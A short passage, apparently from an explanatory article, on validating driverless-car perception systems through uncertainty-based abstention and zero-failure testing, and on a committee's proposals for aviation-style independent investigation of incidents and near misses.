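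Another aim is for networks to report reliably how uncertain they are about each input. A detector could then answer only when its uncertainty is low, and the system could slow down or use another sensor the rest of the time. If the detector answers 80% of images, developers still have to collect 37,500 to get the 30,000 faultless answers that the zero-failure rule requires for an error rate below one in 10,000. They also have to check that the system can cope with the other 20%, which may come in long runs during fog or at dusk, when a second sensor may also work poorly.

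The committee's proposals for systems already in service are easier to carry out. It wants an independent body to investigate incidents, including near misses, and to enforce upgrades that remove the known causes. Aviation has worked roughly this way for decades. Under the proposals, a driverless car company would have to report a case where its software detected a pedestrian too late, even if the person stepped back in time.
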